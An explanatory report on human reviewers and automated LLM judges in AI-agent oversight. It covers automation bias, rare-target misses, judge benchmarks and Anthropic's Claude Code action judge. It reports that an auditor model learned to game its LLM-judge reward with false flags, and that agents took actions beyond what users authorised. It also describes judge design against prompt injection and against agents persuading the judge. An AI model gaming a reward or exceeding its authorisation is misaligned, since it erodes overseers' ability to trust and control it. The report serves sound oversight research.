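A second body of research uses images that stay in view, as a transcript does. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures designed to pose some of the same difficulties as X-rays and luggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did.

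Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, repeated the experiment with 20 young adults. The one change was that half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Who searched | Missed when half the images had a target | Missed when targets were rare |
|---|---|---|
| Wolfe's volunteers | 7% | 30% (1% of images) |
| Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers, no correction | 10% | 31% (2% of images) |
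| Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers, with correction | 4% | 10% (2% of images) |

With the correction key, the remaining difference between common and rare targets was small enough to be due to chance. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often seen the tool but had already pressed "absent" out of habit. One easy improvement to a gate might therefore be to hold each approved message for a few seconds so that the reviewer can take the approval back. This would only help with hasty clicks, though, and someone who reads a transcript for three minutes probably makes fewer of them than the volunteers, who answered in under three seconds on average.

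Radiologists offer a better comparison, because they are professionals who know what they are looking for and take their time. In *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases*, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammography cases with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of an urban hospital over nine months. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a separate session. Readers missed 30% of the cancers in normal work, where cancer is rare, and 12% in the later session, where half of the cases had it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* describes the cancers as fairly subtle, so these are not miss rates for cancer in general. The false alarm rate was somewhat lower in normal work, so radiologists probably missed more cancers there partly because they were more willing to call a doubtful image clear.

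Even so, 30% is far below the 86% in Anthropic's experiment. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the gap is consistent with the idea that a trained reviewer looking for something specific catches much more than someone clicking through prompts to get on with other work.

Suppose that one in 400 of the airline's conversations contains a forbidden promise. A reviewer who spends three minutes on each conversation will see one about every 20 hours, or two and a half working days. The agent may break some other rules far less often. Data from a mobile game about airport security suggest that reviewers are more likely to miss these rarer violations. Players had to spot 78 kinds of illegal item. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that they found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27%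 of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer's average catch rate may therefore hide very poor performance on the rules that an agent seldom breaks, which can include the most serious ones.

When targets are rare, people may get bored and stop paying attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in either 10% or 50% of the displays. After a quarter of the searches, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about the task. People's minds wandered more when targets were rare, and in most analyses this accounted for most of the extra misses. The researchers still think rarity has some direct effect, because the statistical margins were often small and earlier studies had found other causes, such as people looking straight at a rare target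 and rejecting it.

Rarity doesn't always make people miss more. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rarer lesions, even among novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy. When the effect does appear, it is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier attempt by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce it in several ways, including slowing responses and adding a second searcher. The only method that worked was short bursts of searching in which targets were common and people learned whether they had answered correctly, but it also raised false alarms. An airline could similarly give reviewers a batch of known violations before a shift, but they would probably also stop more compliant replies.

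### What people add besides catches

People often step in for reasons other than dangerous commands. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 51% because it had changed more than they asked. Only 34% mentioned risky or destructive commands. The person who set the task has an advantage over a judge who sees only the typed instructions, because they know what they meant. Anthropic's experiment could not have shown much of this advantage, because the planted commands were dangerous whatever the tester wanted.

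Reviewers who did not set the task may still know things the trace leaves out. Suppose a storm closes an airport and the airline suspends its fare conditions at noon, but nobody updates the policy file. An automated judge will flag every refund promise that afternoon, but a reviewer who has heard the news will approve them.

A person may also notice a problem that the rule's author didn't foresee. For example, the airline's agent might not promise a refund but advise the customer to ask her bank to reverse the card payment. The refund rule doesn't cover this, so a judge that applies it as written should pass the conversation. A reviewer from the fares department would see that the airline could lose the fare and would ask for a new rule. If the airline scores its reviewers only against the existing policy, that objection counts as a false alarm.

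A person with the right authority can abandon the task, take the agent out of service or change the policy. Anthropic's judge blocks single actions, and after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session it hands approvals back to the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Experienced users seem to rely more on interrupting the agent than on approving each step. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reports from Anthropic's usage data that new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by the 750th session. Over the same span, interruptions rise from about 5% of turns to about 9%. The figures don't show how many of those interruptions prevented harm, and an interruption can come too late for a command that has already run. Interrupting also depends on someone noticing a problem,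 and only 20% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed logged or audited what their agents did.

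## Do reviewers still judge for themselves once an AI has given its answer?

A reviewer often sees an AI's opinion of a case before forming their own. Suppose the airline runs an automated judge over every conversation and asks a supervisor to confirm the verdicts. When the supervisor opens the refund conversation, the screen already shows "complies" and a short reason. Even without that verdict, the agent's reply may tell the customer that the fare conditions entitle her to a refund, which is what the supervisor has to decide. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer instead of checking for oneself. If the supervisor mostly repeats the judge's verdicts, the review adds little to the automated check, even if the airline carefully records each approval.

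### What wrong advice does to trained readers

Most of the experiments come from medicine, where researchers can compare a clinician's answer with an established diagnosis. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

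| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Every image came with a suggestion, so the results don't show how the radiologists would have scored without one. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the system was simulated, so the figures can't be applied directly to clinical practice. Experience may also protect people better than the table suggests. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed brain scans with and without an AI's markings. When the AI had marked something harmless, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Very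 experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings with or without the AI.

*Artificial Intelligence Models Improve Clinicians' Diagnostic Accuracy* reports a larger test, which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues ran in 2023 with 457 clinicians from 13 US states. The clinicians read short written cases of acute respiratory failure and judged how likely each of three causes was. Without AI they were right 73.0% of the time. Predictions from a sound model raised that by 2.9 percentage points, while predictions from a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. At those rates, clinicians would be more accurate on average as long as fewer than about one in five predictions came from the biased model. An average gain can therefore hide a large loss in the cases where the AI is wrong, which are the cases an organisation adds a reviewer to catch.

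A reviewer can also go wrong when the AI's argument contains a visible flaw. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues with 44 physicians in Pakistan. Each worked through six written cases and could consult an AI. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the AI's suggestions. One patient had drooping eyelids, weakness that worsened through the day, and antibodies typical of myasthenia gravis. The AI suggested ALS instead and cited a muscle test that was not in the file.

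The physicians who received flawed suggestions in three of the six cases averaged 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning across all six, against 84.9% for those who received only accurate ones. If the two groups did equally well on the other three cases, the planted errors lowered scores by an average of about 23 points in the cases that contained them.

### When the AI misses something

For the airline, the worst mistake is a judge passing a forbidden promise. A mammography study by Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham tested a similar situation. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that ten readers interpreted a set of images alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas. In cases where the tool had missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the tool and 39% with it.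 Eye tracking recorded slightly fewer gaze pauses in these cases when the tool was on, which is consistent with readers searching less.

This was a pilot study, and the unaided reading always came first, but a change of that size would matter at the airline. Suppose the agent makes 250 forbidden promises a month and the judge catches 89% of them, leaving about 28. Supervisors who reread every conversation the judge had passed would miss about 8 of those promises if they caught 71%, but about 17 if seeing the word "complies" on the screen lowered their catch rate to 39%.

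### When a reliable AI starts to fail

An organisation may also rely on reviewers to notice that the automated judge has stopped working, for example because the airline changed its fare conditions and nobody updated the prompt. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors notice such a failure. The study had 48 participants, all described as physicians although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with the help of an AI that had supposedly been 96% accurate in validation. The researchers had in fact set the AI's recommendations by hand, so that nine of the first ten were right, then six of ten, then five of ten, and none of the last ten. For those last ten, the picture of the sound wave also came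 from a different recording, as an extra clue that something had broken.

The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was always wrong in the last block and there were only two possible answers, so participants overrode 58% of its recommendations, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin. Only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned on their own that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did when the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed.

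In practice, an automated judge would seldom fail so completely within 40 cases. A slower decline would give reviewers more time to notice it, but the change would be harder to see at any given moment. Schlicker and colleagues think that hospitals and developers are better placed to detect a malfunction than a doctor treating one patient at a time, because they can monitor results across many patients.

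### People also reject good advice

People sometimes rely on an AI too much and sometimes too little, which makes automation bias harder to manage. In the first block of the heart-sound study, the AI was right 90% of the time, but participants who had its help were right only 81% of the time, so they must have overruled some correct recommendations. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which physicians scored 76% with a language model and 74% without it, although the model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided physicians.

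*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found both tendencies in an online experiment on fact-checking, which is closer to policy checking than diagnosis is. People gave the AI's predictions too little weight, largely because they overrated their own judgement. They also made less effort when the AI was confident. A supervisor could easily do the same, skimming conversations where the AI judge seems confident and trusting their own reading too much on the rest.

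The direction of the AI's error also matters. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a mark of 5 out of 10 on a student's exercise. A list beside the exercise labelled each of its five answers correct or incorrect, so the fair mark was easy to work out. Some teachers saw four correct answers, which deserved an 8, and others saw one, which deserved a 2. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the 5 and others that an AI had.

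When the 5 was too harsh, the teachers' own marks were off by an average of 1.4 points if the 5 came from a colleague and 1.6 if it came from an AI. After adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, the researchers estimated the difference at 0.30 points, or 22%. When the 5 was too lenient, the marks were off by 1.9 and 1.8 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI label therefore made teachers more willing to leave an unfairly low mark in place, but not an unfairly high one.

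Goulas and colleagues suggest that a strict AI seems more competent. The evidence for that explanation is weaker than for the main result, because they asked about competence only after the teachers had graded, and the teachers rated AI graders as less competent than human ones in both scenarios.

At the airline, an unfairly low mark is like a "violates" verdict on a compliant reply, so the experiment suggests that supervisors will release too few of the replies an automated judge wrongly blocks. Chen's readers seem to have done the opposite. They cleared 39% of the cases when the tool marked harmless areas, up from 21% without the tool.

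But Goulas and colleagues compared an AI adviser with a human one, while Chen's team compared an AI adviser with none. The teachers also made larger errors when the proposed mark was too lenient, whether it came from an AI or a human (though this may be partly because some disliked giving a 2). So wrong passes could still be the greater danger, even if labelling them as an AI's makes no difference.

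A teacher who left the proposed mark of 5 unchanged was off by three points. When the mark appeared under a colleague's name, the average error was 1.4 to 1.9 points, which means that many teachers stayed close to the proposed mark even when no AI was involved. Hiding the source of a verdict from the supervisor would therefore remove only part of the problem.

### How much carries over to policy checking?

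The effect also appears outside medicine. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which Green and Chen gave people the files of defendants awaiting trial, with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score didn't make their decisions more accurate, because people anchored on it, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in the decisions. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026), teams assessed whether social-science research could be reproduced, and those with AI assistance did no better than those without it.

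Checking whether an agent followed a policy should in some ways be easier than making a diagnosis. A supervisor can compare the agent's sentence with the fare condition, whereas Schlicker's participants had to recognise an abnormal heart from a recording, pictures of the sound and a few facts about the patient. But many of the Greek teachers got a comparison as simple as the supervisor's wrong. They had little at stake, since their only reward was a €0.50 donation to charity for each completed survey.

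Vague rules probably make the problem worse, because they leave the supervisor with no firm answer to compare with the judge's. Goulas and colleagues found more deference to harsh AI marks among humanities teachers, whose grading leaves more room for judgement, although their comparisons between groups of teachers are uncertain. When a rule is vague, the airline may also fail to notice the deference, because nobody can say which verdict the supervisor should have given.

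The experiments also used AIs that were wrong far more often than a good judge should be. Dratsch's system was wrong in 12 of 40 cases, and the heart-sound AI was wrong in half of its recommendations. If a judge were wrong in only one verdict in fifty, reviewers would have fewer chances to learn to distrust it, and people also tend to miss rare targets. Reviewers would probably catch a smaller share of the errors than the participants did, though there would be far fewer errors.

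Working conditions matter too. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, doubts that a claims assessor who approves an agent's output fifty times a day would do better than physicians who knew they were in an experiment. This is an opinion that research can't yet settle. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes most work on human oversight as either conceptual or limited to controlled studies of artificial checking tasks.

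### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that reviewers be made to commit to a verdict before they see the AI's, to prevent anchoring and to leave a record for later analysis. Schlicker and colleagues tested this by having half of their participants classify each heart sound before the AI's recommendation appeared. These participants could then change their answer.

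In the last block, participants who had judged before seeing the AI's answer were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who had seen the answer first. This shows no sign that judging first helps, and it is only weak evidence that it does harm, because each group had 24 people and scores varied widely.

The first answers help explain why, because they were about as accurate in the last block as in the first, and more accurate than the final answers. Participants must therefore have switched away from right answers after seeing the AI contradict them. As the AI got worse, their confidence in their first answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led people to question themselves instead of the AI.

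The airline could prevent supervisors from switching by hiding the judge's verdict, keeping the supervisor's own as final, and sending every disagreement to someone else. Bihorac similarly proposes that when hospitals choose a diagnostic tool, the physician and the AI each record an impression before seeing the other's, and the vendor shows what happens when they differ. The heart-sound study didn't test this arrangement, but the stable first answers count in its favour. Supervisors would have to read each conversation in full, so the airline could use this arrangement only for some of them.

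The AI needs the same protection from the reviewer's opinion. In a trial that Bihorac describes, 70 US-licensed physicians scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when they gave theirs first, a difference that could be due to chance. But in an exploratory analysis of 58 exchanges, an AI that had seen the physician's three diagnoses repeated all of them 48% of the time. When the AI went first, the two lists overlapped completely in only 3% of cases. A supervisor who types "this looks fine to me, do you agree?" will probably get a less independent opinion than one who asks without giving a view.

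### Showing the AI's reasons

Jabbour and colleagues also gave about half of their clinicians an explanation with each prediction, a chest X-ray marked with the areas the model had used. When the model was biased, the explanations recovered little of the lost accuracy. A smaller study, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, found no clear gain from explanations even when the AI was helpful. In that study, 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a highlighted image. The gain from adding the image was not statistically significant.

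A highlighted area shows where the model found its evidence, but not whether the conclusion follows. An automated judge's written reason is more useful, because a supervisor can check it against the trace. Anyone could have checked the AI's case for ALS in the same way, by searching the file for the muscle test, which wasn't there. But a written reason helps only if the reviewer checks it. Mitchell and colleagues warn that users seldom engage with explanations in detail, and that an explanation can itself become an anchor.

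### Training and warnings

All 44 physicians in Qazi's trial had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. The trial therefore can't show whether the course helped, but it shows that trained people can still over-rely on AI. *The harsh verdict gets a pass*, a training module based on the grading experiment, cites a preprint by Puppart and Aru in which a short lesson in AI literacy didn't reduce over-reliance. Familiarity with technology doesn't seem to be enough either. Among the Greek teachers, the AI label had a clear effect only on those who rated their own technological skills highly.

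Warning reviewers that an AI is unreliable may do little to stop them following it. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for people who perform ultrasound scans, cites research in which clinicians followed incorrect advice about chest X-rays even after being told that the system was unreliable. Reviewers' attitudes may matter more than instructions. In a study by Beck and colleagues, which the review also lists, people who were sceptical of AI caught more of its errors. The study doesn't show that an airline can make its supervisors sceptical by telling them to be, and a supervisor who distrusts every verdict will also overrule the correct ones.

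### Giving the reviewer independent evidence

The most encouraging result comes from a second trial by Qazi's group, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious errors in three of its recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The researchers derived these ratings from three language models of different families. The physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

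The physicians in the treatment group received both cues, so the trial doesn't show which one worked. The case-by-case rating seems more likely, because a general accuracy figure doesn't show which recommendations to doubt, and in the heart-sound study such a figure may even have done harm. The higher scores also don't prove that the physicians thought more for themselves, since some may have deferred to the traffic light instead of to ChatGPT. The researchers had planted the errors, so there was no particular reason to expect the other models to make them too. When language models make mistakes on their own, several models may make the same ones, and the light would then stay green despite the error.

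For the refund rule, the airline could use code instead of a language model to retrieve the fare conditions for the customer's ticket and show them to supervisors beside the agent's sentence. Supervisors would still have to decide whether the sentence was a promise, but they would no longer have to rely on the AI judge for what the ticket allowed.

### Does long use wear away the skill to review?

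Even a remedy that works today depends on reviewers who know the subject, and relying on AI may gradually leave them knowing less. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that operators get less practice as a system does more, which leaves them less ready for the rare case that needs them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply this to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". A supervisor who learned the fare conditions over years of handling refund calls may know them less well after two years of confirming verdicts, and a colleague who joined last month may never learn them. The three researchers also fear a feedback loop, in which developers train systems on the approvals of tired reviewers and end up with output that is confident and easy to skim.

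The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper with no new experiment. It draws on research into other kinds of automation, developers' accounts of their own fading attention, and early brain recordings that showed weaker connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Brain activity during essay writing is only indirect evidence of how well a reviewer can spot a forbidden promise. Schlicker and colleagues cite a 2025 colonoscopy study on the risk that AI erodes manual skill. That study is more relevant because it concerns professionals at work, but it was observational, so something other than the AI may also have changed.

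Bihorac reports an experiment in which researchers randomised 496 fourth-year medical students in China and analysed 389. One group could ask an AI for answers, another had an AI that only asked them to explain their reasoning, and a third had no AI. A week after the AIs were withdrawn, all the students faced the same difficult case. Of those who had started with the reasoning prompts, 24.6% diagnosed it correctly, compared with 14.4% of those who could get answers from the start and 9% of those who had worked alone.

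The students who had worked alone did not do best, which suggests that using AI does not always weaken people. This is a single case, though, and the students were still learning, so it is weak evidence about experts who lose a skill they once had. The effect of using AI may depend on what it requires users to do, so the airline's screen could ask the supervisor which sentence might break the rule before it shows a verdict.

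Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. They recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI. At the airline, supervisors could judge a few dozen conversations each month with the verdicts hidden, which would keep them in practice. If an expert had already labelled the same conversations, tracking how often the supervisors agreed with the expert would show whether their skill was fading.

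## How accurately do automated judges apply a written policy?

An airline whose supervisors read a few dozen conversations a month relies on its automated judge to check the rest. *CompliBench*, which uses dialogues with planted violations, is the closest test of this job. It contains 318 dialogues: 85 from an airline, 111 from healthcare and 122 from insurance. On average, a dialogue has 16.6 turns, of which 3.7 violate a guideline.

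Yang and colleagues report three scores. On compliant turns, the judge gets credit only if it passes the turn and names the right guideline. On violating turns, it gets credit for flagging the turn, even if it names the wrong guideline. A conversation counts as correct only if the judge names the right guideline and gives the right verdict on every turn. The ranges below cover the three industries.

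| Judge | Compliant turns right | Violating turns flagged | Whole conversations right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88–92% | 91–95% | 49–57% |
| GPT-5 | 92–93% | 78–84% | 28–47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78–87% | 82–90% | 21–39% |
| GPT-4o | 83–90% | 51–57% | 11–18% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44–49% | 26–32% | 1–2% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned for this task | 87–89% | 87–89% | 39–51% |

The conversation score is stricter than the airline needs, because a single turn assigned to the wrong guideline makes the whole conversation count as wrong, even if the other fifteen verdicts are correct. If GPT-5's mistakes had been spread randomly across turns, it would have judged roughly one in five airline conversations entirely correctly. It got almost half entirely right, so its mistakes must be concentrated in some of the conversations.

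The last row shows a small open model that the researchers trained further on 1,400 airline examples, with reasoning written by GPT-5. It flagged more violations than GPT-5 did in all three industries, although it was trained only on airline examples. However, the same software generated the training and test dialogues, so the small model may have learned quirks of the planted violations, and its lead could shrink on real calls.

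### Where the judge goes wrong

Yang and colleagues read through GPT-5's errors, 208 on compliant turns and 256 on violating ones. The most common was choosing the wrong guideline, which accounted for 57% of the errors on compliant turns and 70% on violating turns. Sometimes the verdict is still correct. In one insurance call, the agent thanked the caller after arranging a transfer, and GPT-5 correctly passed the turn but cited the rule about transfers instead of the rule about closing a call. On a violating turn, the same confusion can make the judge miss the violation, because the agent's faulty reply resembles another step of the procedure and the judge approves it as that step.

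GPT-5 also flagged compliant turns because it required exact wording where the guideline allowed a paraphrase, or required steps to happen in an order that the guideline didn't specify. It passed violating turns because the agent had done something similar to what the guideline required, as with the agent that took down the wheelchair claim itself. In healthcare, it often missed that the agent had skipped a step, such as asking the caller to upload a document.

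The study concludes that judges are too strict on compliant turns and too loose on violating ones. This is partly true by definition, because a judge can only err on a compliant turn by flagging it and on a violating turn by passing it. It is more useful to know what causes the errors. If the airline's software records which step of a procedure the agent has reached, giving the judge that information might remove many of them.

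The violations were also unusually hard to spot. The researchers generated several versions of each one and had two LLM judges read the resulting replies. They kept a version only if one judge confirmed that the agent's behaviour had changed and the other missed the breach. Violations in ordinary traffic are not selected this way. This selection can also favour mislabelled cases, because a judge may pass a reply because it complies.

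In another respect, the test is easier than real work, because every violation had to be visible in the text of the dialogue, whereas some real breaches show only in the booking records. The airline could therefore see accuracy above or below GPT-5's 78–84%. GPT-5 also dates from August 2025, and newer models have done well on a related test.

### Long traces

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, present RuVerBench, a set of 2,458 checks. Each check pairs a piece of AI work with one requirement, and the judge decides whether the work meets it. Two groups of people labelled every check independently, agreed on 90.4% of them (kappa 0.81) and settled the rest by rechecking the evidence.

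The set contains research reports, which average 7,100 tokens (the word fragments in which models read text), and traces of coding agents, which average 49,400 tokens and include failed attempts, repairs and the results of many tool calls. The researchers scored judges on balanced accuracy, which averages the percentage of met requirements that a judge passes and the percentage of unmet requirements that it fails, so a judge that guesses scores 50.

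| Judge | Research reports | Coding traces | Coding traces, system and project rules only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7 | 86.5 | 87.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 | 88.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 | 89.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 71.6 | 66.8 |
| People | 94.5 | 90.5 | – |

The best judge in each domain was about as accurate as the people, a much better result than *CompliBench* would suggest. This is partly because Peng and colleagues removed the requirements that were ambiguous or that nobody could check from the available evidence, about 6% of the original set. They also gave the judge one requirement at a time, so it didn't have to identify which rule applied, the step that caused most of GPT-5's errors in *CompliBench*.

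Every judge in the table did worse on the coding traces, and the small model's performance fell far more than the others'. Their length is probably one cause, but coding traces also contain more events whose order matters, and the researchers did not vary length on its own. An example based on a real case shows how a judge can check for the wrong thing. A user asked a coding agent to paste a secret key from a file. The agent refused, but its refusal quoted a hidden instruction that it was supposed to keep secret. The judge was supposed to check whether the agent had revealed the hidden instruction, but it passed the reply because the agent had not revealed the key.

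Giving the judge several requirements per call saves money because it reads the trace only once. This had little effect on accuracy for research reports. On coding traces, every model tested lost accuracy once a call contained four or five requirements, often by more than ten points. The airline's conversations are much shorter than coding traces, so it may be able to check several rules per call, but it should measure the loss in accuracy before putting the whole rulebook in one prompt.

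Asking the same judge several times and taking the majority verdict also helped, but votes beyond the first three to five added little. This is because repetition removes only random errors and does not correct a judge that consistently misreads a rule.

### A judge that flags nearly everything

The worst result comes from the flight-booking environment of Mishra and colleagues, who used an LLM judge for four of their 20 rules. These rules required the agent to mention premium options when they were available, suggest a return flight when a customer asked for a one-way ticket but might plausibly come back, get explicit confirmation before changing a booking, and never reveal internal fare codes. The paper does not name the judge model.

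The two human annotators agreed almost perfectly (kappa 0.985). In the 207 cases where they gave the same answer, the judge matched them only 39.6% of the time (kappa 0.084). A program that passed every case would have matched them 80% of the time.

| | People: violates | People: complies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: violates | 38 | 121 | 159 |
| Judge: complies | 4 | 44 | 48 |
| Total | 42 | 165 | 207 |

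The judge caught 90% of the violations, as good as many judges in *CompliBench*, but it also flagged 73% of the compliant cases. A flag was therefore weak evidence of a violation, since only 24% of the flagged cases were violations, compared with 20% of all cases. Precision by rule was 65% for premium options, 18% for fare codes, 12% for return flights and zero for confirmation before a change.

The confirmation rule also shows a risk of training another system on a judge's verdicts. Mishra and colleagues trained a small model, the auditor, to play a customer and provoke the booking agent into breaking rules. The auditor earned a reward for each violation the checks reported, and for these four rules the judge's verdict counted towards the reward. During one training run, the number of times the judge flagged the confirmation rule rose from 133 to 302. The researchers also checked the rule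 with code that looks for a booking change without a preceding confirmation, and it found no violations in the flagged cases.

When the researchers evaluated the finished auditor, the agent searched for flights 461 times but held or booked one only nine times, so there was hardly anything to confirm. The auditor had apparently learned to produce conversations that the judge wrongly flagged for unconfirmed changes. A second auditor, trained with a method that uses only the best and worst of several candidate messages, showed no such rise in these flags.

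The false flags had little effect on the study's main measure, the number of the 20 rules that an auditor could get the agent to break at least once. When everything was rescored with code, the best auditors' totals fell from twelve rules to eleven, and the ranking of the methods stayed the same. An airline relying on the original scores would have had a nearly correct list of the rules its agent broke, but a badly wrong count of how often it broke them.

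The 39.6% figure should not be taken as typical of automated judges, because the prompt asked for the verdict before the explanation and nobody outside the team can tell how capable the model was. But the team had tested the judge before relying on it. They had it judge 50 conversations repeatedly, and its verdicts agreed more than 90% of the time. This test measured consistency rather than accuracy, and many organisations might also have stopped testing there.

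### Consistent judges and correct judges

Norman and colleagues found the same problem among judges that compare two answers. They showed each pair of answers in both orders and repeated the comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B gave highly repeatable verdicts (above 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the answer in one position about 63% of the time and Qwen 3 8B about 69%. A fair judge would pick each position half the time. A compliance judge usually reads one output, so it has no position to favour, but it can misread a rule just as consistently.

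The gap between raw agreement and kappa also depended on the test cases. It was 34 to 41 points for the 21 judges on MT-Bench, where people had chosen the answer they preferred. It averaged 24 points on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, and 10 points on a third set. So a reader can't convert a supplier's claim of "85% agreement" into a kappa without knowing which test cases the supplier used.

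The kind of question also changes which judges do well. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.49 on MT-Bench and 0.88 on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. Norman and colleagues did not test policy rules, but their results are a good reason not to choose a judge for policy compliance from a general ranking.

Medical studies show similar variation between rules and between judges. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compares three LLM judges with a human consensus on chatbot replies to users who show signs of psychosis. Average agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.56 for Kimi to 0.75 for Gemini. On single criteria, such as whether the reply validated a delusion or failed to refer the user to help, kappa ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. A judge with a good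 average across a whole rulebook can therefore still apply one of its rules badly.

In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), GPT-5.5 reached a kappa of only 0.26 with the stricter of two clinicians, while Grok, the best of the four judges, reached 0.55. Of the 50 replies, GPT-5.5 passed 17 that this clinician failed. With so few replies, the gap between the two judges could be partly due to chance, but the result shows that a recent model won't necessarily agree with an expert.

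### Anthropic's judge for agent actions

Anthropic's judge in Claude Code decides whether the user has authorised an action before the action runs. Its policy prohibits more than twenty kinds of action, such as mass-deleting cloud storage or disabling logs, with exceptions, and users can add their own rules. The judge doesn't check actions that only read information. It also doesn't check edits to files inside the user's project, because the user can review those edits later through version control.

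The judge receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's messages so that the agent cannot talk the judge into approving something. It also removes the results of tool calls, because a web page or file might contain hostile instructions. When Anthropic left both in, the judge did worse on a test of actions that went beyond what the user wanted. When the judge received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that the user had plainly asked for.

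With this design, if the agent cancels "job abc123", the judge can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up. The design is also better for checking an agent's actions than for checking what it says. An airline could not use it to enforce the refund rule, because the forbidden promise would be in one of the messages that Anthropic removes.

Each action first goes through a fast filter, which answers yes or no without reasoning and errs on the side of blocking. If the filter blocks the action, the same model looks again and reasons before it decides. In March 2026, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, Anthropic published these error rates:

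| Test cases | Fast filter alone | Filter and second look |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic staff's agents: wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went too far: missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data: missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second look removes nearly all the false alarms, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the filter had stopped. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge had identified the danger but then wrongly treated something the user said as permission. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a PR is a proposed code change) has not given permission to overwrite the project's history.

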